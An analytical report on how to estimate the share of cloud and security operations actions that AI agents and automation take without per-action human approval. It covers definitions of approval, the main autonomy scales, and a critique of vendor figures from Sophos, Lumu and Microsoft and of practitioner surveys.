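# Estimating the Share of Cloud and Security Actions Taken Without Human Approval

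## What counts as an action taken without approval

Cloud companies and security teams let software make changes to live systems, such as restarting a service that has stopped responding, cutting an infected laptop off the network, or disabling an account whose password was stolen. Only some of these changes wait for a person's approval. In the last few years, AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to work toward a goal and choose the steps themselves, have started making such changes alongside older automation. Anyone estimating the share made without approval first has to define "change" and "approval", because vendors, survey firms and researchers use both words in several ways.

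### From the first signal to the fix

An organization's security operations center (SOC) is the team and tools that detect attacks and respond to them. Some organizations instead pay an outside firm to do this work, a service called managed detection and response (MDR).

Suppose an employee opens a bad attachment and the security software on the laptop detects a program behaving like malware. It raises an alert, which is a single warning. Other software adds information about the laptop and its owner, and may group the alert with related ones, such as an alert about an odd login from the same account, into a case. An analyst or an AI agent then searches the logs to work out what happened and reaches a verdict. If the verdict is "malicious", the case becomes an incident, which is a confirmed problem, and a person or software isolates the laptop, disables the account and removes the email from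 other people's mailboxes.

A person may decide at several points here. Months earlier, somebody chose the settings that control what the software may do by itself. During the case, a person may settle the verdict, or may only decide whether the isolation goes ahead. The next morning, a person may check whether it was right. According to *Agentic SOC explained*, a page from the security software vendor Vectra AI, most real deployments put the human checkpoint between verdict and action. The checkpoint is a configuration choice, and the same software can usually run with it switched off.

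A cloud fault goes through similar stages. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (November 2026), gives the example of a payment service whose new release keeps objects in memory without limit. Memory fills up, and the program stalls while it tries to free space. Payment calls slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the extra traffic pushes response times past the company's target, which triggers an alert. Somebody then has to group the alerts, find an owner for the problem, narrow down the suspects, explain the mechanism, and fix it. Restarting the service lowers response times for a while but leaves the fault in place, whereas rolling back the release removes it.

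A person can decide who owns the problem, which explanation to believe, and whether to restart or roll back. Suppose a controller restarts the service five times overnight without approval, and in the morning an engineer approves the rollback. Five of the six actions ran without approval, but only the rollback fixed anything, so a count of actions doesn't measure how much the software accomplished.

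Most of the work in both stories is reading, such as querying a log. Reads need their own count because they change nothing, and a system that runs thousands of queries an hour would make the other categories hard to see in a combined total. A disposition is a decision to close or escalate an alert or case. An action is an operation that changes the state of a system, like the restart or the isolation. An AI agent can close ten thousand false alarms in a week without taking any actions. Closing alerts can still do harm, since the attacker is still inside if one of them was real, but letting an agent close alerts is a different kind of delegation from letting it switch off servers.

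The *Security Autonomy Matrix*, an August 2026 guide for security leaders, draws the lines differently. It sorts what an AI agent does into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. Isolating a laptop is a write because the agent can reconnect it, while killing a process is a delete because the contents of its memory can't be recovered. Both are actions in the sense above. But the guide also counts editing a ticket and closing a duplicate bug report as writes, so a firm that counted its "writes" would include some dispositions along with actions.

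### Four things people call approval

Per-action approval means that a person decides on a particular action before it runs. People often call this having a human in the loop. In the simplest case, an analyst sees a request to isolate one named laptop and clicks yes. An analyst at an MDR firm counts as a person too, even if the customer never hears about the decision. Classification is harder when one click starts a playbook, a prewritten set of steps, that disables an account, isolates a laptop and removes a message from every mailbox that received it. If the screen listed the targets, the analyst counts as having decided on all of them, though they may not have read the list. If the playbook found forty more mailboxes after the click, nobody decided on those, and it makes more sense to count those removals as unapproved.

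With standing approval, a person authorizes a whole class of actions in advance, so each one runs without a new decision. For example, a mail filter quarantines a message this morning under a policy that an administrator wrote last year. The administrator approved the policy but couldn't have considered this message, which didn't exist yet. The quarantine therefore counts as an unapproved action, meaning one that ran without per-action approval, even though the company had authorized the filter to do it.

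Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls this kind of advance permission an "action envelope". An accountable person sets the bounds, the machine acts within them at its own speed, and people audit a sample afterwards. Ghanem thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are about whether the term means approval of each action or of an envelope. That seems right, and it explains how two honest companies can both claim that humans approve what their software does while running very different operations. Envelopes vary a lot in how much they allow. One sample grant in the *Security Autonomy Matrix* would let an agent isolate up to five workstations by itself after a high-confidence detection, with anything more referred to a person. The guide also gives every grant an expiry date, after which the agent has to ask each time until someone renews the grant. Under that rule, last year's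 mail policy might have lapsed, in which case this morning's quarantine would have needed a person's approval.

A veto window falls between the two. The software announces that it will restart a service and proceeds unless someone objects within five minutes. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) reproduces a classic ten-level scale of automation that puts this arrangement at level six. If nobody objects, the engineer on call may have read the notice and thought it was fine, or may have been asleep. The audit record (the log entry that shows which identity did what and when, and sometimes who approved it) will probably look the same either way. The restart therefore counts as unapproved unless there is a recorded decision, such as the engineer pressing a button to let it go ahead early.

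If the engineer objects, the restart never runs, so it isn't counted. Suppose a team vetoes half of the actions its software proposes and lets the other half run by not responding. Nobody approved the actions that ran, so the share taken without approval is 100% even though the team is clearly paying attention, which is why vetoes need a separate count.

Review afterwards is the weakest of the four. If a system isolates a laptop at 3 a.m. and an analyst marks the decision correct at 9 a.m., the laptop has already been offline for six hours, so the mark can't be approval in any useful sense. Some classifications are looser. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalog, lists an email spam detector as "human-on-the-loop", a label that normally means a person watches and can intervene while the system acts. The catalog requires only that people can override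 the detector's decisions afterwards. By that standard, almost any system whose actions can be undone would count as supervised by a human. Whether an action can be undone is worth knowing, but it isn't evidence that a person approved it.

### The unapproved share

The quantity of interest is a fraction:

unapproved share = U / N

N is the number of actions of a stated class that ran in a stated place and period, and U is how many of those ran without per-action approval. N includes actions that people carry out by hand, since a person decided on each one. A firm that leaves them out will report a higher share.

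An example with invented numbers shows why the stated class of action matters. In March a company quarantines 900 emails, all under a standing policy, and disables 100 accounts, 10 of them without asking anyone. Its unapproved share is 91% overall (910 of 1,000) but 10% for disabling accounts. Both figures are correct, but the first would mislead a reader who cares about software locking employees out of their work. If a phishing campaign in April raises the number of quarantined emails to 2,900 and the account numbers stay the same, the overall share rises to 97%, even though nobody has changed a setting or given any software more authority.

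The share also depends on where actions are counted. Companies often let software isolate ordinary laptops without approval but require approval before it acts on an important server, so the shares for the office and the data center can differ widely. An MDR firm can also count across all its customers or within one.

*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026), written from Microsoft's Azure networking group, reports that AI agents resolved 96.6% of "qualified incidents" without human intervention. The denominator is incidents, not actions, and one incident may involve many actions or none. It also includes only the categories of incident that the team had cleared for the agents, which grew from 12 to 47 over six months. The network had about 3,000 incidents a day when the project began. The 96.6% figure alone is not enough to work out what fraction of all incidents the agents resolved without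 human intervention, or what share of a particular action, such as device restarts, was taken without approval.

### Why rules and agents need separate counts

For decades, antivirus software has quarantined files and spam filters have quarantined email without human approval. Cloud platforms have also long restarted crashed programs automatically. These are examples of rule-based automation, in which software runs steps a person wrote in advance when a set condition is met. If a count combines these actions with those of AI agents, the unapproved share will be high at nearly any large company, as it would have been before language models became widely known.

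Malik's history of cloud network operations describes five generations. In the first, engineers did everything by hand, and in the second, they ran scripts when they judged it necessary. In the third, rules triggered the actions and people handled the exceptions. The fourth brought in AI, but only to recommend fixes, and a person approved each one. AI agents act without approval only in the fifth. A company that moved a task from the third generation to the fourth would therefore see its unapproved share fall as it adopted AI. Malik lists the wait for human approval as a drawback of the fourth generation, which is slower than rules on familiar faults. A change in the unapproved share, in either direction, is therefore poor evidence of whether AI agents are taking over.

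The two are hard to tell apart in practice, partly because "AI agent" has no accepted definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds that leading AI companies stress different properties: OpenAI emphasizes that an agent accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that a language model directs its own process. Independence alone is not enough to identify an agent. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, points out that a thermostat operates independently but cannot reason about goals. The same is true of an antivirus scanner.

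Zhao and colleagues treat a system as agentic if it has at least two of four properties: an explicit operational goal, a running record of its investigation or hypotheses, repeated selection of what to look at or which tool to use, and a decision to stop, escalate or act based on new evidence. This clearly excludes the scanner, but it may not exclude an elaborate playbook, which has a goal and can branch on what it finds. For counting, it is probably better to classify an action by who or what chose it. If a person wrote "when X, isolate the machine" and X happened, the action counts as a rule's. It counts as an agent's if the agent looked into the case and picked isolation from several options, even if it then used an existing playbook to isolate the machine.

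Companies also have a commercial reason to overstate how autonomous their products are. Vectra AI notes that the research firm Gartner has warned of "agent washing", the practice of selling ordinary automation or a chat assistant as an autonomous agent.

### Autonomy scales

Many publications describe software by its level of autonomy instead of by the share of its actions taken without approval. The practice is older than modern AI. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, which Parasuraman and others later refined. The levels of driving automation for cars are the best-known descendant.

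Zhao and colleagues rank a system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision. An L0 system scores or ranks data it is given. An L1 system, a copilot, retrieves and recommends. An L2 system investigates by itself but can only read. An L3 system carries out an action that a person has explicitly approved, and an L4 system carries out reversible actions that people approved in advance as a class.

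The OECD's simpler scale has four levels. Lassiter and Bent reproduce it, and PPC Land describes the same levels in its account of the OECD's February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. With no action autonomy, the system recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. With low autonomy, the system acts only if a person approves. With medium autonomy, it acts unless a person stops it, as with the five-minute restart. With high autonomy, it acts without human involvement. An OECD (2021) slide deck on classifying AI systems already listed these names.

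The third scale, from *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025), is specific to the SOC. It adapts the driving levels into five, from manual work at Level 0 to nearly unsupervised operation at Level 4. According to Vectra AI, *ACM Transactions on Internet Technology* published the framework in July 2026. The preprint labels Level 3 "Human-in-the-Loop" but describes analysts who supervise from a distance and step in when the AI flags something uncertain or new, which is human *on* the loop on the OECD scale.

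The scales also put the important boundary in different places:

| Scale | Highest level at which a person approves each action | First level at which the system acts without that |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | L3 | L4 |
| OECD | Low | Medium |
| Mohsin and colleagues | Level 2, for critical actions | Level 3 |
| Ghanem | L2 | L3 |
| *Security Autonomy Matrix* | L2 | L3 |

On one scale, "Level 3" describes a product that asks for approval before acting, but on three others it describes a product that acts without asking. If a vendor quotes a level without naming the scale, readers can't tell whether the product asks for approval.

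An autonomy level describes what a system may do, or the most it has done, not how often it acts without approval. A controller that may restart one kind of service unattended but must ask about everything else is at L4 in Zhao and colleagues' terms, even if that restart happens only twice a year. A system at a lower level can also take most of its actions without approval. Mohsin and colleagues' example of Level 2, "AI acts with human approval", is a system that starts isolating machines automatically and waits for confirmation only on critical servers and privileged accounts. If nearly all the infected machines are ordinary laptops, nearly all of its isolations could run unapproved.

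Mohsin and colleagues also score autonomy from 0 to 1, which makes it even easier to confuse with a share of actions. Their formula is A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T), where C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk, T is the analyst's trust in the system, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. If C, R and both weights are 0.5 and T is 0.6 (invented values), A is 0.8. This score represents how much independence the task and the analyst's trust would justify. It is not calculated from a count of actions, so it does not mean that 80% of actions were taken without approval.

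These ratings also rest on different evidence. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) rates agents by inspecting their code for the impact they could have and the oversight built in, which can establish what a system is able to do before anyone has run it. Zhao and colleagues rate only what a system did when its developers evaluated it. Of the 22 systems built on language models that they audited, 14 were copilots, 6 could only read, and 2 had the authority to change anything. These counts describe the research literature up to August 2026, but they can't be used to estimate the share of restarts that go ahead unapproved at a working company, because they count systems rather than restarts.

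Lassiter and Bent list one frequency measure, the human intervention rate, which is the fraction of tasks in which a supervisor had to step in. Subtracting this rate from 100% does not give the unapproved share, because the rate counts tasks, each of which may contain many actions, and because it counts both approvals beforehand and rollbacks afterward as interventions. If a system isolates the wrong laptop without asking and an analyst reconnects it an hour later, the intervention rate and the unapproved share both go up.

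## Company figures and how marketing inflates them

Most of the available percentages come from companies that sell the software. These figures are usually based on cases, incidents or "workflows" rather than individual actions, so they don't directly show the share of actions taken without approval. They are still useful because they come from systems running in thousands of organizations, and readers can often tell from the wording around a number what it leaves out.

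### Sophos and the 52%

In 2026, the British security company Sophos published results from a year of running AI agents in its managed detection and response (MDR) service, which has 40,000 customers. AI closed 52% of cases from start to finish without requiring human intervention. Sophos gave the percentage without the number of cases.

A case is whatever passes Sophos's own filters. The system takes in tens of millions of detections a day, discards noise, groups related signals, and passes on only what seems to need attention. If engineers loosened the filters so that another thousand obvious false alarms became cases each week, and the AI closed all of them, the 52% figure would rise while the analysts did the same work. Nothing suggests that Sophos has done this, but a change to the filters alone could raise next year's figure.

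The bigger problem is that the 52% counts dispositions, not actions. Consider two hypothetical firms that each have 1,000 cases, of which AI closes 520, so both could truthfully repeat Sophos's sentence. At the first firm, 500 of those 520 are false alarms that need no action, and the AI isolates a laptop in each of the other 20. Analysts handle the remaining 480 cases and approve 180 actions, so 20 of the 200 actions, or 10%, are unapproved. At the second firm, all 520 are real infections, and the AI isolates a laptop and disables an account in each, which makes 1,040 actions. The analysts' cases are mostly ambiguous and lead to only 60 approved actions, so about 95% of the firm's actions are unapproved.

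Sophos is probably closer to the first firm. It says its AI has taken over the volume of work that used to fill junior analysts' days. Much of that work is sorting out false alarms. Sophos also keeps a person in the loop for high-stakes decisions. But the company insists that the metric covers more than triage and containment, so some of the closures must include a response. Without a count of actions, the range can't be narrowed much further.

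The 52% does support the more modest conclusion that, across a very large customer base, more than half of dispositions seem to happen without a person deciding on the particular case. Analysts give standing approval by setting the boundaries within which the AI closes cases. However, the phrase "without human intervention required" would still be true if an analyst glanced at some of those cases anyway.

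Sophos's other headline number is 89 seconds, the time from the creation of a case to a fully automated response. The figure covers only cases that AI "is authorized to resolve", a group chosen in advance because they don't need to wait for a person, so it excludes cases that waited for an analyst. In the announcement's headline, Sophos omits this condition and claims to have compressed "threat response" to 89 seconds, without giving an earlier time for comparison or stating whether 89 is a mean or a median.

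The starting point for the measurement also varies. Sophos' brochure *AI speed. Human judgment* counts the same 89 seconds from the alert, not from the opening of a case. If grouping alerts into a case took two minutes, a response 89 seconds after the case opened would come 209 seconds after the alert. The two descriptions agree only if cases open almost immediately. That may be how the system works, but a customer comparing response times between firms would want to know.

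### Lumu: 45.3%, or 98%

Lumu (2026) announced in March that Autopilot, its product for investigating signs of compromise in customers' networks, had independently closed 45.3% of all "confirmed compromise incidents" over the previous year. Lumu's own detection software confirms these incidents before Autopilot starts work, so the denominator may still include false alarms. If it doesn't, this is a tougher test than Sophos's. Lumu also lists closing, escalating and remediating as separate outcomes that Autopilot chooses between, so closing an incident may mean changing nothing on the network. In that case, the 45.3% is another count of dispositions.

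On its product page, Lumu advertises a much larger figure for the same product, claiming that 98% of incidents are "automatically operated". It describes Autopilot's work as monitoring, muting, closing and escalating incidents. Escalating means handing the incident to a person, so if all four count as operating, the 98% includes incidents that people had to deal with. The two figures could easily both be right. If they covered the same incidents, Autopilot would have closed 45.3% and monitored, muted or escalated another 52.7%. A reader who saw only the product page would think that people deal with 2% of incidents.

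Lumu's largest figure is 7.2 million workflows. In the subtitle of its March release, Lumu says Autopilot executed them over the past 12 months. In the first paragraph, it says Autopilot executed them since its introduction in 2024, and that each one was an end-to-end investigation and remediation without human intervention. Both can be true only if Autopilot executed almost no workflows before March 2025.

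The release also allows a rough check on how big a workflow is. Lumu credits Autopilot with eliminating over 17,000 hours of manual triage in the same 12 months, or about 8.5 seconds for each of the 7.2 million workflows. An analyst could not investigate and remediate a compromise in that time, so either most workflows are small steps that nobody would have done by hand, or the hours cover only some of the workflows. In a later post, Lumu calls the total "more than 7 million autonomous automations", which slightly supports the first explanation because it sounds more like individual automated steps than investigations.

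### Investigating without acting

Microsoft has advertised that its internal security team uses custom AI agents to autonomously investigate 75% of incoming incidents. Investigating is mostly reading, so an agent with no power to change anything could investigate 100% of them. The figure doesn't show who reached the verdict in those incidents or who approved any action that followed.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), an account from Amazon's cloud business, is more useful because it separates reads from all other actions. It describes an agent that diagnoses alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm fired because a model's responses were stalling halfway through. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had ruled out the competing explanations and added a diagnosis and a recommended next step to the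 ticket. The on-call engineer read and considered the diagnosis, then typed one sentence saying what to do.

Reads make up 96.9% of this agent's tool calls, the individual requests it sends to other software. Somarouthu adds that the rest "can be gated", meaning that the team can require approval for them. If the agent makes 1,000 calls and a person approves all 31 that aren't reads, the agent takes no action without approval, even though 96.9% of its calls run without it. A less careful writer could use the same logs to claim that the operations agent works "97% autonomously", which Somarouthu doesn't do.

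### Azure SRE Agent, from 35,000 to 1.5 million

Microsoft's figures for Azure SRE Agent are the best public example of a number whose meaning has changed. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. The agent investigates faults in services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and can fix some of them if its owners allow it. Microsoft uses it internally and sells it to customers.

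| Date | Incidents | What the agent did with them | Period | Engineering hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | – | – | – | over 20,000 in total |
| March 2026 | 35,000+ | "mitigated" | – | over 20,000 "every month" |
| April 2026 | 35,000+ | "handled autonomously" | nine months | 50,000+ |
| August 2026 | 1.5 million+ | "processing", with "up to 50%" resolved without a human | – | – |

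In November 2025, Microsoft employee vyomnagrani (2025) wrote in *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* that the agent had saved over 20,000 engineering hours in total. In March 2026, when the product went on general sale, Microsoft gave the same number as a monthly rate. At that rate, the agent would save 180,000 hours in nine months, but the nine-month total given in April 2026 was 50,000, or about 5,600 a month. Savings may have risen sharply in early 2026, with the March post describing only the latest month. It seems at least as likely that someone turned a total into a rate while copying it from one announcement to the next.

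The reported number of incidents stayed the same, but the verb describing them changed between "mitigated" and "handled". Mitigating an incident means stopping the harm, for instance by restarting a service, whether or not anyone has found the cause. "Handled autonomously", the phrase AbdulAziz (2026) used in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, could mean that, or it could mean that the agent investigated alone and left a recommendation for an engineer. FORSMILE's *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology blog, pointed out the change of verb in October and found no official explanation of either the phrase or the change.

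Other details in the April post support the weaker meaning. AbdulAziz describes a range of autonomy that runs from help with investigations to "automating remediation proposals", which are not the same as actions. The post also says the agent is "even resolving some issues autonomously", which would be an odd way to introduce 35,000 autonomous resolutions. The only engineer quoted praises the agent for handling quota requests that people used to process by hand, and for clues that gave the engineer's own investigations a head start.

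According to the same post, the team behind Azure App Service, which hosts websites, cut the time to mitigate live incidents to 3 minutes, from an average of 40.5 hours when only people did the work. FORSMILE notes that Microsoft doesn't say whether the two times cover the same kinds of incident, whether the 3 minutes is a mean or a median, or when the human-only period was. A few low-priority tickets left open for weeks can raise an average to 40 hours. If the agent handles only familiar faults with a known fix, most of the reported improvement could come from comparing different incidents.

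Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that by August the agent had spread to over 3,000 internal services, processed over 1.5 million incidents and resolved "up to 50%" of them without a person. Half of 1.5 million is 750,000, about 21 times the April figure. But "up to 50%" is a maximum, so the real number could be far lower.

Some of the jump may be growth. If the 35,000 had been everything the agent worked on up to April, its load would have had to rise from roughly 130 incidents a day to more than 10,000. Wider adoption doesn't explain that increase. Microsoft reported 1,300 agents in March and 3,000 services in August, which are different units but suggest that adoption roughly doubled. A few teams with very many incidents could explain it, though. The Azure networking group that Malik describes had about 3,000 incidents a day, and one team with that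 volume would add 35,000 incidents in twelve days.

A new definition could explain the jump just as well. "Processing" an incident seems to require less than mitigating one. If the agent opens a ticket, reads some logs and passes the ticket to an engineer, it has processed the incident. By that standard, it might have processed several hundred thousand incidents by April and mitigated 35,000 of them. The August figure also has no start date, so it may include incidents from as far back as the first internal trials.

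"Up to 50%" is the hardest figure to interpret because it could be the best result for any one service, month, or type of incident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent resolves half of one service's 10,000 incidents and 4% of the 490,000 incidents in all the others. "Up to 50%" would be accurate, but the overall share would be 4.9%. If the earlier figure meant what it seemed to mean, 35,000 incidents resolved without a person would be 2.3% of 1.5 million, which gives a rough floor. The four announcements would then only place the share somewhere between 2% and 50%, and "resolved" may include faults that cleared up by themselves before the agent did anything.

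The August numbers appear to be the latest. Microsoft's posts around its Ignite conference in November 2026 promote new features, and the worked example in Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) is rather cautious. An alert fires at 2:07 a.m. for a store's checkout service. The checkout team's agent traces the slowdown to a shared network gateway and asks the networking team's agent to investigate, which finds a recent configuration change. Because undoing the change affects a live system, the agent asks for approval. An engineer approves, and the service is back to normal by 2:21. Two agents did nearly all the work, but the unapproved share was zero because the only change to a live system was the rollback, which the engineer had approved. In another November post, Microsoft introduced a version of the agent for Azure Container Apps that can only read and propose fixes. If Microsoft counts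 those sessions as incidents processed, the total will grow again even though the agent will have made no additional changes.

### One month, seven percentages

The first of the two invented firms above had 1,000 cases. AI closed 520 of them and isolated 20 laptops without approval, and analysts approved 180 other actions. The following details, also invented, give the firm's marketing department many numbers to choose from. The AI gathered evidence on 980 of the cases before closing them or passing them on. 540 cases were of familiar kinds that the firm had authorized it to close. For the customer with the best result, it closed 34 of 40 cases. It also ran 50,000 log queries. Separately, an old mail filter quarantined 5,000 emails under a rule that someone wrote years ago.

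| What the firm could print | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that AI took without approval | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Share of cases that AI closed | 520 of 1,000 | 52% |
| "Up to" this share of cases closed by AI | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| Share closed, among cases AI may close | 520 of 540 | 96% |
| Share of actions that "our AI platform" took without approval, mail filter included | 5,020 of 5,200 | 97% |
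| Share of cases that AI "handled" | 980 of 1,000 | 98% |
| Share of steps completed without a human, queries included | 50,020 of 50,200 | 99.6% |

The mail filter line may be exaggerated, depending on what the firm means by "AI platform". Everything else is accurate, so a buyer learns little by asking whether a vendor's figure is true.

Some of these devices are easier to undo than others. Choosing the cases in advance does little harm if the firm also publishes the size of the chosen group. Here the authorized cases are 54% of the total, and 96% of 54% gives the original 52%. Malik's 96.6% of "qualified incidents" would be much more useful if it came with the size of that group. "Up to" still gives an upper limit. Changing the unit from actions to cases is worse, because the 10% can't be calculated from the 52% without a count of actions. A change of verb is the hardest to detect, because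 a reader comparing this year's 98% "handled" with last year's 52% "closed" couldn't tell from the numbers that only the definition had changed.

A single figure can combine these devices. Lumu claims in its release to reduce analyst workload by "up to 69.9%", a best result reported to a tenth of a percent. The decimal makes the figure look measured, and it probably was, for the customer with the largest reduction.

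### Agent washing

Counting the old mail filter as AI is a small case of agent washing. Gartner, which did much to spread that term, has a commercial stake in how people classify these products. Vectra AI counts four warnings about mislabeling in Gartner's October 2025 report, which gave "AI SOC Agents" their name. The report separates agents, which act autonomously, from "Cybersecurity AI Assistants", which only help a person. A vendor whose product answers analysts' questions has an obvious reason to want it classified as an agent. In a June 2025 press release, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI, across all industries, actually did.

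Relabeling affects the figures in this section because none of them separates rules from agents. Sophos had automated responses before it had an "agentic SOC", and a reader can't tell how much of the 52% comes from agents and how much from fixed rules. The same is true of Lumu's "automations". It would be unfair to accuse either company of agent washing on this evidence. But if a company moved all of its existing rules under an AI brand, its AI figures would jump in a single quarter without any change in its operations.

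Companies can also announce products before customers can use them. Vectra AI tracked one cloud vendor that announced nine categories of security agent in April 2025. In August 2026, the vendor's documentation showed that its trial included one agent, for triage and investigation, limited to ten runs an hour, or 240 a day. Paying customers may get more. The agent may well be genuine, so this isn't agent washing in the strict sense, but an estimate of adoption based on the announcement would have been badly wrong. Vectra AI sells security software and benefits from doubts about a rival, but dated documentation is fairly solid evidence.

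### Selling human control

The same companies also have a reason to emphasize human control. Buyers want fewer people on the night shift, but they also want someone to be accountable when the software makes a mistake, such as locking the finance department out of its accounts. Sophos therefore advertises 52% of cases handled entirely by AI in a brochure that also promises specialists who "govern every autonomous action" and "Humans in command". AbdulAziz reports 35,000 incidents handled autonomously, but says in the same post that everything the agent does happens within "human approval checks". Microsoft writes in *Rethinking cloud operations with agentic observability* that human oversight "remains essential".

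These statements can be consistent, since a company can describe standing approval as governing every action. The April post is harder to reconcile, because the agent can't have mitigated 35,000 incidents by itself if a person approved each change. If it did mitigate them by itself, at least those incidents must have been covered by standing approval. "Handled" may also have mostly meant "investigated", which would fit both statements.

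Company figures can therefore be too low as well as too high. A vendor that sells to hospitals or banks may describe a policy written last year as human approval, and so understate how much its software does on its own. The direction of the error probably depends on the intended reader. Announcements and product pages stress autonomy, documents for cautious buyers stress control, and Sophos's brochure stresses both.

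### Two cases where outsiders checked

Nobody outside Sophos, Lumu and Microsoft has published a check of their figures against internal records. The nearest examples of what such a check can find are two American cases from 2025, one about restaurants and the other about online shopping. Neither is direct evidence of how honest security and cloud vendors are.

Presto Automation claimed that its voice system for restaurant drive-throughs eliminated the need for people to take orders. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, issued an order over the company's statements about the system. The SEC found that the vast majority of customers' orders needed human intervention. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

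Nate was a shopping app that promised to use AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors, from whom Nate had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that the share of purchases the software completed without a person was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines filled in the checkout forms by hand. The Nate figure is an allegation, so it has less weight than the SEC's finding.

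In both cases, the customer couldn't see the people doing the work. An MDR service could likewise use software that sends difficult cases to an overseas contractor, then credit the AI in its monthly report. There is no evidence that any company in this section does so. Still, "without human intervention" should mean without intervention by any human, including the vendor's staff, and a customer usually sees only whether its own employees were involved.

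The SEC and the prosecutors could demand internal records, which no customer or journalist can do. They also had fairly specific claims to test. Investigators can show that a system did not eliminate human order-taking, but it would be much harder to show that an agent did not "handle" 35,000 incidents when nobody has defined the word. Such enforcement may even lead companies to make vaguer claims, since a precise denominator gives an investigator something to disprove.

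### What the vendors have that nobody else does

The best defense of company figures is that nobody else could produce them. Sophos has a year of records from 40,000 customers. Academic tests are much smaller. One research design for a SOC run by several AI agents, summarized by Vectra AI, was tested on 5,000 events and a simulated network of 50 machines. Surveys can reach hundreds of companies, but they collect what managers believe about their systems. A vendor's number is worth having when the alternative is no number from live operations. Sophos's results are strong evidence that AI closes cases unattended outside the laboratory.

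Vendors also have legitimate reasons for publishing so little. Their records belong partly to their customers, and it would help attackers to know which detections trigger an automatic response and which wait for human approval. A company that publishes a carefully measured automation rate of 10% will also lose sales to a competitor that claims 98% without measuring carefully, even if the two products behave identically.

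Vendors could still publish totals. An attacker would learn almost nothing about any one customer from a count of isolations across 40,000 customers, split by whether a person approved each isolation beforehand. Such a breakdown can be brief, since Somarouthu separated reads from all other actions in half a sentence. Lumu already offers customers a single view of the actions taken by analysts and by Autopilot, so it must store something close to the data needed to calculate the unapproved share. The company with the best evidence on that share could probably publish it after a few database queries, as long as its logs record who approved each action.

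## Practitioner surveys

Because vendors publish few counts of actions, much of the public evidence comes from surveys that ask security or cloud staff what their organizations let AI do. These surveys count respondents rather than actions, so a company whose AI agent isolates one laptop a year counts as much as one whose agent isolates five hundred a day. Permission to act alone, like an autonomy level, also doesn't show how often the software does so.

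At best, a survey measures how many organizations have given AI standing approval for at least one class of action. If 14% of respondents say their AI may act alone, the share of actions taken without human approval could still be almost anything.

### What security teams say they allow

The largest of the security surveys comes from Darktrace, which sells AI software that detects and stops attacks. For the company's report, *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners in 14 countries in October and November 2025. Respondents reported the level of AI autonomy in their SOC at the time. The table gives their answers for the whole sample and for four roles, including chief information security officers (CISOs).

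| Answer | Everyone | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: AI can act independently, including some remediation actions | 14% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Medium: AI can act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| Low: AI only recommends | 13% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| None: AI plays no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
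| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a smaller survey with more specific answers. Kohgadai is a marketing director at Prophet Security, which sells AI that investigates alerts, and the firm ViB ran the survey. Of 250 security leaders and practitioners, 40% run AI in their SOC, 56% are evaluating or piloting it, and 4% have no plans to use it. 13% limit AI to read-only triage, 44% let it recommend actions for a person to carry out, 30% let it execute low-risk actions automatically, and 13% extend that to medium-risk actions. Nobody grants it full unsupervised autonomy. These four shares add up to 100% without a category for the 60% who don't run AI, so they almost certainly describe only the 100 or so respondents who do. Among those AI users, 43% (30% plus 13%) let AI take at least some actions without per-action approval.

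Kohgadai also found that 57% of AI users require a person to review every verdict before closure. The same share, 57%, have AI that executes nothing (13% plus 44%), but the two groups may not be the same people. A team that lets AI isolate laptops under a standing approval, but has an analyst review each verdict before closing the case, would belong to both the 57% who require review and the 43% whose AI executes some actions. Respondents could name more than one kind of check. Among the AI users' organizations, 40% have senior analysts spot-check verdicts, 19% rely on accuracy figures from the vendor, and 5% have no formal process.

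Sapio Research surveyed more than 450 CISOs and SOC leaders in four countries for *The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report* (2026) from Torq, which sells software for automating SOC work. Of those surveyed, 72% were comfortable with fully autonomous AI handling incidents of medium severity and below, and only 3% wanted human approval for everything. Far fewer use AI than are confident in it. Torq's summary sheet, *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026), reports that 97% are confident in AI for triage but 35% use it there. The figures are 95% and 37% for remediation, and 92% and 37% for containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading. A later Torq post, *The Blueprint for a True AI SOC*, puts the share using AI for triage at 37% instead of 35%, without explaining the change.

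"Using AI" for containment includes using AI that suggests an action, such as isolating a laptop, and waits for a person to approve it. So at most 37% of respondents have AI that contains attacks without approval, and the true share is probably well below that.

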